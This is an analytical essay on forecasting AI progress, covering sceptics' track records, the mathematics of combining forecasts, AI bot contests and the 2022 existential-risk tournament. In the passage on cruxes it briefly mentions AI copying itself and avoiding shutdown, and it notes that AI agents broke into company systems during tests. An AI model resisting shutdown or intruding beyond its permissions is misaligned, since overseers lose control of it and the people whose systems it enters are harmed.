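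First, someone has to make the model into a product reliable enough for a particular job. A model that is right 95% of the time may do impressively in a test but be too unreliable to prescribe drugs. People then have to learn to use the product, and firms have to reorganise around it, as factories did for electricity. Regulators and insurers slow this down most where mistakes are dangerous. A faster model doesn't shorten these later steps much, so the slowest of them limits how quickly the technology spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor also think benchmarks exaggerate progress, because passing a bar exam is a small part of being a lawyer.

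If the sceptics are right, AI should keep setting records while most firms change slowly and total employment hardly moves. The data for 2026 mostly fit this so far. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites census figures showing that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, half of firms would use it by about 2031. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

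Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that there was no widespread job loss, but that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap could be an early sign of a larger change or remain limited to junior jobs.

Revenue growth is the strongest evidence against slow adoption. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI has probably more than quadrupled since the end of 2025, although a few heavy users, such as software firms, could account for much of the spending. A year and a half is also too short to test a forecast about decades. While most firms aren't using a technology, it can be hard to tell whether it will spread slowly or is about to spread very fast.

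### Were they better on deployment than on capability?

Counting only forecasts specific enough to grade, the sceptics' record looks like this.

| Forecast | Year | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: text-only models will never learn that objects move with a table | 2022 | Capability | Wrong |
| Barnett and Besiroglu: at most one milestone by the end of 2025 | 2022 | Capability | Wrong |
| Caplan: no As on five of six exams by January 2029 | 2023 | Capability | Almost certainly wrong |
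| Marcus: AI won't be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Capability | Right |
| Marcus: no system does more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Capability | Right |
| Brooks: no lab robot that brings parcels indoors before 2025 | 2018 | Capability | Right |
| Brooks: no conversational agent with long context before 2023 | 2018 | Capability | About right |
| Brooks: no driverless taxis in ten cities before 2025 | 2018 | Deployment | Right |
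| Brooks: no driverless taxis in 50 cities before 2028 | 2018 | Deployment | Very likely right |
| Brooks: no taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | 2018 | Deployment | Disputed |

The sceptics were right on about four of the seven capability forecasts and two of the three deployment forecasts. That difference means very little, because all three deployment forecasts come from one man and concern one technology. He also says he didn't foresee the fast deployment of another technology, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

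All three failures concerned written or academic tasks and date from shortly before GPT-4, so three sets of people could have made the same mistake about how fast language models would improve. Sceptics did better when they rejected an extreme claim with a close deadline, or when the task involved handling physical objects. It is reasonable to expect them to do well on deployment too, because deploying a capability takes longer than building it, but so far that expectation rests mainly on this argument rather than on a record of forecasts.

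### When benchmark gains don't refute a sceptic

When a model sets a new benchmark record, sceptics often reply that benchmarks don't measure what matters. This is fair if their forecast wasn't about benchmark scores. Narayanan and Kapoor said from the start that high exam scores wouldn't quickly change the professions, so a higher exam score doesn't count against their forecast. A benchmark can also be a poor test of the ability it is named after. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that researchers have found contamination from training data in many widely used ones.

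The reply changes the standard if the sceptic earlier used failure on the same kind of task as evidence. In 2020, Marcus argued that language models lacked a real grasp of concepts, and he listed simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong as evidence. Later models could answer most questions of that kind. Marcus says his main claim was that training on more data wouldn't by itself fix false statements and bad reasoning. That claim may be true, since companies have also relied on other methods. But if GPT-2's errors were evidence that language models lacked a grasp of concepts, the later models' success must be at least some evidence that they have one.

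Sceptics can avoid this problem by saying in advance what would prove them wrong. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho did so in August 2026. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they will lose $240,000 if American GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on the other side, so they need to believe the chance of such growth is at least 20%.

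A sceptic can be broadly right about AI and still lose a bet because its terms were badly chosen. Kling (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, discusses a fellow blogger's bet that AI won't greatly change the economy by February 2029. One condition is that no occupational category in the official American statistics loses half its jobs. He would lose if a tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000, even if the rest of the economy looked normal. Kling gives him about a 60% chance of winning.

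Caplan has made a second bet, about the economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he explains that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Output would have to grow by about 7% a year to quadruple by 2044. Caplan will again decide the result himself.

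## Do outsiders' forecasts improve a combined forecast?

A forecaster with a poor record can still improve a combined forecast, because errors on opposite sides of the truth cancel out when people average their answers. Someone who always expects too much may be useful in a group that always expects too little. But the same person makes the average worse if the group was already about right, and on a single question nobody knows beforehand which is the case. Research on real crowds mostly favours small groups chosen for their past accuracy. Outsiders can qualify for such groups, but only if their own past forecasts were accurate.

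### The squared error of an average

Suppose n people forecast a number. Their forecasts are x₁ to xₙ, the average is m and the outcome is y. Each person's error is the distance from her forecast to the average plus the distance from the average to the outcome:

xᵢ − y = (xᵢ − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(xᵢ − y)² = (xᵢ − m)² + 2(xᵢ − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average this over all n people. The middle term disappears, because the distances above the average exactly cancel the distances below it. Rearranging the rest gives

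(m − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

So the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the same result for weighted averages. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also holds for probabilities, where y is 1 or 0 and the squared errors are Brier scores.

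According to *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the identity guarantees only that the squared error of the average is never greater than the members' average squared error. A group can therefore have diverse forecasts and still be badly wrong. Scott Page, who made the identity well known as the "diversity prediction theorem", has argued that large diversity implies a small error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that this doesn't follow, because more diversity can come with a larger average error among the members.

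### One outsider, two outcomes

Suppose four analysts forecast that an AI company's revenue will be $12 billion, $14 billion, $14 billion and $16 billion, and an outsider forecasts $60 billion. The table shows what happens if revenue turns out to be $33 billion or $14 billion.

| | Average squared error | Variance of the forecasts | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 33, analysts only | 363 | 2 | 361 |
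| Outcome 33, with the outsider | 436 | 340 | 96 |
| Outcome 14, analysts only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Outcome 14, with the outsider | 425 | 340 | 85 |

If revenue is $33 billion, the outsider's forecast is the least accurate of the five, off by $27 billion compared with $21 billion for the worst analyst. Yet including it raises the mean forecast from $14 billion to $23.2 billion and cuts the mean's error from $19 billion to $9.8 billion. If revenue is $14 billion, including her forecast moves the mean from exactly right to $9.2 billion too high. The variance of the five forecasts is 340 in both cases, so the amount of disagreement doesn't show whether including the outsider improved the mean.

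The median is 14 with or without her forecast, so anyone who publishes only the median hides her view. Similarly, the median expert forecast of 33% for the LEAP coding question did not show that a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. The mean of $23 billion is also misleading, because nobody in the example expected revenue near that figure.

### When one more forecaster helps

Call the group's error e and the new forecaster's error d, with a plus sign for forecasts that are too high and a minus sign for those that are too low. If the group has n members, the error of the new mean is (ne + d)/(n + 1). The mean improves if

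|ne + d| < (n + 1)|e|

Dividing by the size of e turns this into a condition on the ratio of the two errors:

−(2n + 1) < d/e < 1

If the new forecaster errs on the same side as the group, she improves the combined forecast only if her error is smaller than the group's. If she errs on the other side, she can improve it even with an error up to 2n + 1 times as large as the group's.

The four analysts' mean forecast was $19 billion too low, so adding any forecast between $14 billion and $204 billion would have improved it. The upper limit is $171 billion too high, nine times the mean's original error. The ideal fifth forecast was $109 billion, which would have brought the mean to the actual figure of $33 billion. A fifth analyst who said $10 billion would have been closer to the truth than the outsider but would have made the mean worse.

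In a large group, a forecast that is far off can still improve the average, but only slightly. If 99 analysts had given a mean forecast of $14 billion, adding the outsider's would have raised it by less than half a billion dollars.

Nobody can check this condition before the outcome is known, because it depends on whether the group's forecast is too high or too low. The outsider's higher forecast raises the mean from $14 billion to $23.2 billion, which makes it more accurate only if revenue ends up above $18.6 billion, the halfway point. To justify including her forecast on this question, someone would need evidence that the analysts' forecasts are too low.

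Forecasters can use past errors to judge whether adding an outsider would correct a bias in the combined forecast or create one. Those errors are available for AI companies' revenue and most benchmark scores, but not for economic growth after the arrival of transformative AI, so nobody can tell which effect adding someone who expects 30% growth would have.

Forecasts on many questions can show whether including a particular person improves the group's mean forecast. If her errors are unrelated to those of the mean, adding her to a group of n people reduces the mean's expected squared error as long as her own is less than 2n + 1 times that of the mean without her. In a group of four, her typical error could be almost three times that of the existing mean and adding her would still help. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) derives a more general condition that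 includes each person's bias and the correlations between people's errors. It concludes that adding a less skilled person is sometimes better than adding a more skilled one, if her predictions differ enough from everyone else's.

Their ideal addition is someone whose judgments rise when the group's fall and fall when the group's rise, which would be hard for a real person to do. A permanent optimist doesn't qualify. She can offset a group's permanent pessimism, but an analyst could do the same by adding a fixed amount to the group's average.

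Davis-Stober and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on sports betting in which people made biased predictions. The crowd's average was not very accurate, but they call such a crowd "wise" because its average was still better than its members' individual predictions. Someone relying on the forecast may reasonably want more accuracy than that.

### Shared errors

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. The formula for correlated questions applies to forecasters too. Suppose each person's error has a variance of 100 and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.6. The average of ten forecasters then has an error variance of 64. With 1,000 forecasters it is just over 60, and adding more people can never bring it below 60. The average of three less skilled forecasters, each with an error variance of 169 but with errors uncorrelated with one another, would have a lower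 error variance of about 56.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, explain that independent judges are more likely to "bracket" the truth, with some too high and others too low, but found that many people don't see why this matters. They told 96 adults about five committee members whose forecasts of film attendance missed by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how far off the average of the five forecasts would be, 67 of the adults said 30. That is right only if all five always err in the same direction, because whenever they bracket the truth, the error of the average forecast is smaller than the average of their errors.

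People who forecast AI share many sources of error. They read the same papers, look at the same charts and may copy each other to protect their reputations. In the 2022 tournament, most participants' forecasts for AI benchmarks were too low, so even the median forecasts were too low.

Outsiders aren't automatically independent either. Ten bloggers who all expect AGI soon and read each other's posts may add little more than one of them would. A forecaster with different evidence is more useful. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) gives the example of American households, which expected the inflation surge of 2021–22 while central bankers and other experts played it down. Households know little macroeconomics, but they see prices in shops every week. But this is one remembered success, and a group that always expected high inflation would also have been right.

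A larger crowd can even be less accurate when it decides by majority vote. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of being right on half of all questions, which are easy, and a 40% chance on the other half, which are misleading. One person is right 60% of the time. If people answer independently, a majority of five is right about 63% of the time, but a majority of 101 is right only 51% of the time, because it is nearly always wrong on the misleading questions. The Santa Fe Institute describes research by Mirta Galesic and colleagues that similarly found five to seven randomly chosen people were likely to outperform larger groups on questions such as who will win an election.

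### Choosing how to combine forecasts

An outsider's influence depends on how the forecasts are combined. A median depends on how many forecasts are on each side of it, not on how far away they are. In the revenue example, it would take five outsiders at $60 billion to move the median to 60. This protects the combined forecast from jokes and typing errors (one entry of 600 instead of 60 would push the mean above 130), but it also gives little influence to a lone forecaster who knows something the others don't. Some organisers compromise by dropping the most extreme forecasts and averaging the rest.

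Probabilities can also be combined by averaging either the probabilities themselves or their odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The usual way to average odds is to average their logarithms and convert the result back into a probability. The table compares the methods for two invented groups of five.

| Method | Four say 2%, one says 60% | Four say 20%, one says 0.01% |
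|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 20% |
| Average of probabilities | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Average of log odds | 4.6% | 5.0% |

Averaging probabilities gives a lot of influence to a forecaster who takes an unlikely event seriously and little to one who dismisses it. Averaging log odds does the reverse, so a single forecaster who is nearly certain that transformative AI won't arrive can pull the combined probability far down, and one who gives exactly 0% brings it to zero.

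Neither the average nor the median is always the better way to combine forecasts. In the first group, the average (13.6%) has a better expected Brier score than the median (2%) only if the event's true chance is above 7.8%, the midpoint between them.

Some forecasters then push the combined probability towards 0 or 1. Suppose three people each start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had seen all three pieces would be at about 93%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving odds of about 12.7 to 1. Analysts can get the same result by raising the odds of the average to a power, in this case 3. If all three people had found their evidence in the same report, 70% would already be right.

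Pushing an average toward 0% or 100% therefore makes sense when people with separate evidence agree, but it makes a shared error worse. Squaring the odds of the experts' 8.6% forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad would have lowered it to 0.9% and worsened its log score from 2.45 to 4.74. Aitchison and colleagues instead keep the averages of their AI forecasts between 5% and 95%. This slightly worsens scores on questions that are nearly certain, but it avoids extremely bad ones.

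The remaining choice is whose forecasts should count most. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, discuss equal weights, weights that a regression estimates from past data, and averaging only the best performers. Estimated weights are less stable than equal weights and need a lot of data. The 2022 tournament had 169 participants but has only 38 resolved questions, which is far too few to estimate a separate weight for each person.

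Weighting people by their own accuracy can also undervalue someone whose errors offset the others'. In the revenue example, the outsider would get the smallest weight because her error is the largest. But with revenue at $33 billion, removing her would make the mean of all five worse, while removing any one of the analysts would improve it. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* proposes weighting judges by how much they contribute relative to the group. In a study of 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, these weights did better than both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy alone. A second study found similar results with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank.

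The method worked because it identified people who consistently beat the crowd, so a contrarian who is usually wrong would get no weight.

### Small crowds chosen by record

Averaged forecasts usually beat a single person's, even if that person has a very good record, according to *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016). Mannes and colleagues give the example of Sung Won Sohn, an economist who ranked first in the *Wall Street Journal* survey. In the next half-year, his forecasts of growth and inflation ranked 34th and 32nd among roughly 50 economists.

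"The Wisdom of Select Crowds" tested ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the top few, a compromise between following the best person and averaging everyone. The data included 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices from laboratory studies, and about 28,000 professional forecasts of the American economy made between 1969 and 2009. Groups of three to six chosen this way were almost certain to beat the person with the best record, and were often more accurate than much larger crowds.

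Averaging the forecasts of a few people with the best track records works because it is easier to identify several good forecasters than the single best one. Their errors can still cancel, and the first three to five people provide most of the benefit of averaging. But the method depends on having track records that predict future accuracy.

*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, reports similar results from fantasy football, where people pick real players and score points for how those players perform. About 2.5 million people played in the 2012–13 season. A simple model based on how long people had played and how well they had done explained 23% of the variation in their scores, so luck mattered a lot but skill was detectable. Groups that the model picked in advance made better choices than the whole crowd. According to *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for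 medical image annotation*, results in the fantasy football study got worse as the group grew, although having more than one expert helped.

The method of collecting forecasts may matter less than the choice of forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared prediction markets with polls that ask for probabilities and found them equally good at identifying elite forecasters. It recommends using small, select crowds with either method.

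Selecting people by track record rather than job title gives outsiders a fair chance. Samotsvety and Eli Lifland would qualify for a select crowd on technology questions. Organisers would need to consider each person's whole record, though, because Denrell and Fang's results suggest that picking people for one spectacular success would bring in some of the worst forecasters.

Choosing a select crowd is harder for transformative AI. Fantasy football players get a score every week, and the economists in the survey were forecasting only six months ahead. The superforecasters had excellent records on politics but underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more than experts did. Members of a select crowd can also share an error, particularly if they all succeeded by using the same method.

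### Ten AI systems or 274?

Contests between AI forecasting systems, or "bots", provide unusually clear evidence on whether larger crowds are better, because organisers can combine hundreds of bots on the same questions. Metaculus runs a regular contest between bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

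A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten, losing to the professionals by 12.08 points a question. Every other team of 30 or more bots also did worse. The larger teams included weaker forecasters, and any variety they added didn't make up for it.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the organisers choose the best bots. If they choose and score the bots on the same questions, some of the ten will be there by luck and the small team will look better than it is. The fair test is to choose the team on one set of questions and score it on another, as Goldstein and colleagues did with football seasons.

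Many bots also run on the same few language models, which make very similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, measured the effect using 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus contest. To find the best combination of five forecasts, they tried all 101 ways of drawing them from five models, with at most three from any one model.

The best combination used two forecasts from an OpenAI open-weight model with extra training in forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. Without it, the best available combination scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar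 that one could replace the other.

Grok 4 therefore did what a good outsider should do, but it was also nearly as accurate as the other models, which most of the 274 bots presumably weren't. The study is small and reports no confidence intervals. It also chose the best combination using the same questions it scored that combination on, so the exact gains are uncertain.

### Scenarios nobody else had considered

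An outsider can also be useful by describing an event nobody else had thought of, even if her probability for it is far too high. A combined forecast can only cover questions somebody has asked. Once she has described the event, other people can estimate its probability without giving her estimate any weight.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts mainly for contingency planning. They think governments should prepare for an early arrival of AGI the way defence planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Suppose an outsider gives some AI disaster a 60% chance, and everyone else, after hearing her argument, gives it 2%. If the others are right, including her forecast would do little to improve the average. But a plan that costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of damage is worth making at any probability above 1%, so it is worth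 making even at the others' 2%.

Planners also need to know why people disagree. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to find out whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. They also want researchers to involve historians of technology and cognitive scientists, who might notice assumptions that AI specialists share. They suggest choosing in advance the observable signs that would make planners reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Planners can draw further signs from outsiders' scenarios.

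This use of dissent is hard to evaluate because people remember the strange scenarios that came true and forget the others. A fair test would have to limit the number of scenarios and collect them before anyone knows the outcomes.

For example, researchers could ask 30 outsiders and 60 experts to each submit five scenarios for the next three years, with a date and an observable event in every scenario. The researchers would randomly split the experts into two groups of 30 and keep all the scenarios sealed. After three years, a jury that had not seen the scenarios would list the 20 AI developments that had mattered most. Other judges, who didn't know who had written each scenario, would then check which of these developments each group had described.

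The researchers would then count how many developments the outsiders and the second expert group each added to the first expert group's list. If the outsiders added five and the second expert group added two, that would be some evidence that outsiders contribute something that additional experts would not. If both added five, the benefit came from asking more people. The researchers should also report how many scenarios never happened, since planners have limited time to read them.

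A faster experiment, taking weeks rather than years, could test whether outsiders' scenarios improve planning. Researchers could randomly assign planning teams to receive either ten expert scenarios or five from experts and five from outsiders. All the teams would write plans and then face a simulated crisis, designed by a separate group that hadn't seen the scenarios. Independent judges would score how well each team coped. The results would depend on how realistic the crisis was.

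## Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust on the long run?

Choosing forecasters by their record helps with transformative AI only if people who are accurate about next year are also more accurate about the next few decades. There is little evidence that they are. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters forecast both short-run questions and risks up to 2100. Their accuracy on the questions that have resolved so far is almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI was.

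### The tournament's forecasts for 2100

The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The medians for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
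| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

(The last two rows count only the experts on AI.)

The AI experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and few participants changed their minds in four months of discussion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions (59). In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he also says many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

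Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters and the experts. In a follow-up survey, the organisers told participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

The experts weren't typical of people who study these risks. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. A commenter on the announcement says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suggests that those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

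Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Skill at this could be a sign of good judgment, but the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say, and they are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

### Why the missing correlation settles nothing

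The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. These results do not show that both sides are equally likely to be right, or that the truth lies between them.

One problem is that 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly, and a noisy measure hides real relationships:

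observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill)

Suppose that better forecasters tend to give lower estimates of AI risk, with a true correlation of −0.4, but that skill accounts for only a tenth of the variation in scores. The observed correlation between scores and risk estimates would be about −0.13. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.15 in size to be statistically significant, so the institute would probably not detect the relationship.

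Most of the resolved questions also had little to do with the disagreement. The participants who worried most about AI and those who worried least gave similar forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give an event the same probability, its outcome can't show which of them is the better forecaster. The experts did forecast AI benchmarks better, but being right about how fast AI will improve doesn't make someone right about whether it will kill people.

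Even waiting until 2100 would hardly help show which group to trust. Anyone can score the forecasts then only if humanity survives, which the superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance and the experts 97%. If it does, someone who had trusted both groups equally should move from 50% to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't soon be embarrassed by the outcome. That may be right, but someone who sincerely believes that AI will become dangerous only after 2030 would give the same pattern of forecasts. The explanation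 also gives no reason to trust the superforecasters, who won't soon be embarrassed by their long-run forecasts either.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two experts, and a concerned group of eleven experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts.

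The participants forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the project, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the change came from outside events rather than the other side's arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

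The disagreement is hard to blame on laziness or misunderstanding. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. For a possible crux, a participant estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and what she would then believe about the risk after a yes or a no. Rosenberg and colleagues give an illustration. A concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a yes has a 20% chance. She would fall to 6.2% after a yes and rise to 29.7% after a no. These numbers are consistent, because

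0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The researchers used such estimates to calculate how much the answer to a question should change each person's forecast, and how much it should narrow the gap between them. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

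Good cruxes are hard to find for a mathematical reason. A person's possible revised forecasts must average out to her current one. If two people assign the same probability to a yes, neither can expect the answer to change the gap between them on average, however strongly each would react to it. They can expect the answer to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely a yes is. These groups didn't disagree enough on most questions about the next few years. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes, although people who argue about AI often discuss them.

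Both groups thought AI would probably surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%). They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing, since they gave similar chances that AI would cause extinction or other severe harm over the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group).

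The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. AI agents have since broken into companies' computer systems during tests. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would show whether the sceptics meant it, and would be more useful than waiting for the cruxes to resolve in 2030.

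### How accuracy falls with distance

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few remembered successes or failures. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce results. Old forecasts are a poor substitute because many are too vague to score.

The evidence is better for forecasts within a year. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. This is a large difference, but the finding doesn't show how far ahead the superforecasters' advantage lasts.

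Tetlock happened to collect forecasts that cover decades. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored the answers after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

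| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Added error for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than non-specialists. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage, so expertise helped with only one of these two slow-moving political questions.

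Going from 5 to 25 years ahead added about 0.04 to the Brier score for nuclear weapons and 0.10 for borders. Some of this increase reflects less certain outcomes rather than worse judgment, because more borders change in 25 years than in five. Someone who knew exactly how many of the 40 cases would change within 25 years, but not which ones, would have scored 0.17. The forecasters did slightly better, at about 0.15, so they still had a little skill at 25 years.

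These results are encouraging for long-range forecasting in general, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which forecasters had a fair chance of doing well. The groups were tiny, and participants spent about a minute on each country. They could consider which countries already had weapons programmes, whereas someone forecasting transformative AI has nothing similar to consult.

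The 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war are a closer parallel to AI risk.

| Chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists scored better because nobody had used a nuclear weapon by 2022. But the two groups' forecasts for 50 and 100 years are nearly identical, so knowing which group was more accurate up to 2022 hardly changes the estimate for 2097. The specialists' lead also depended on a single event, nuclear war, not happening. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, their average log score would have been 3.21, worse than the others' 2.63.

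Without waiting until 2097, anyone can check whether a person's forecasts for different periods fit together. If the risk each year is f and doesn't change, the risk over T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A constant risk of 0.5% a year gives 5% over ten years, 12% over 25, 22% over 50 and 39% over 100, which is close to what the specialists said. The others said 13% over ten years, which implies 1.4% a year and 75% over a century, but their forecast for the century was 42%. They may have expected the world to become safer, or they may not have worked out how risks add up. Tetlock and colleagues found that proliferation specialists' forecasts fitted the constant-risk formula best. Checking forecasts for consistency can reveal careless ones decades before the outcome is known, though a consistent forecast can still be wrong.

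### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now answer the same short-run questions as people, and their results raise the same problem. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. The best one, from a company called Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, which no system had done before.

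A system slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily be "statistically indistinguishable" from them. For Cassi's system, a test of whether its accuracy differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data are quite consistent with equal skill. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

The superforecasters had also last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024. To compare their old answers with AI forecasts on new questions, the institute uses a statistical adjustment, which it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated, though they normally do better in teams that keep revising their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation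 of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objections are reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A contest with live human opponents has since given similar results. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, but in Metaculus's summer contest ten professionals had finished almost level with the ten best bots.

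The Metaculus Cup covers four months, so winning it shows little about forecasts for 2050. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that even the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. He considers whether these errors all come from one mistake about how fast AI would improve, or whether starting from historical base rates works badly for AI. Researchers he spoke to said that telling an AI system to assume rapid AI progress doesn't fix the problem, because the system just raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

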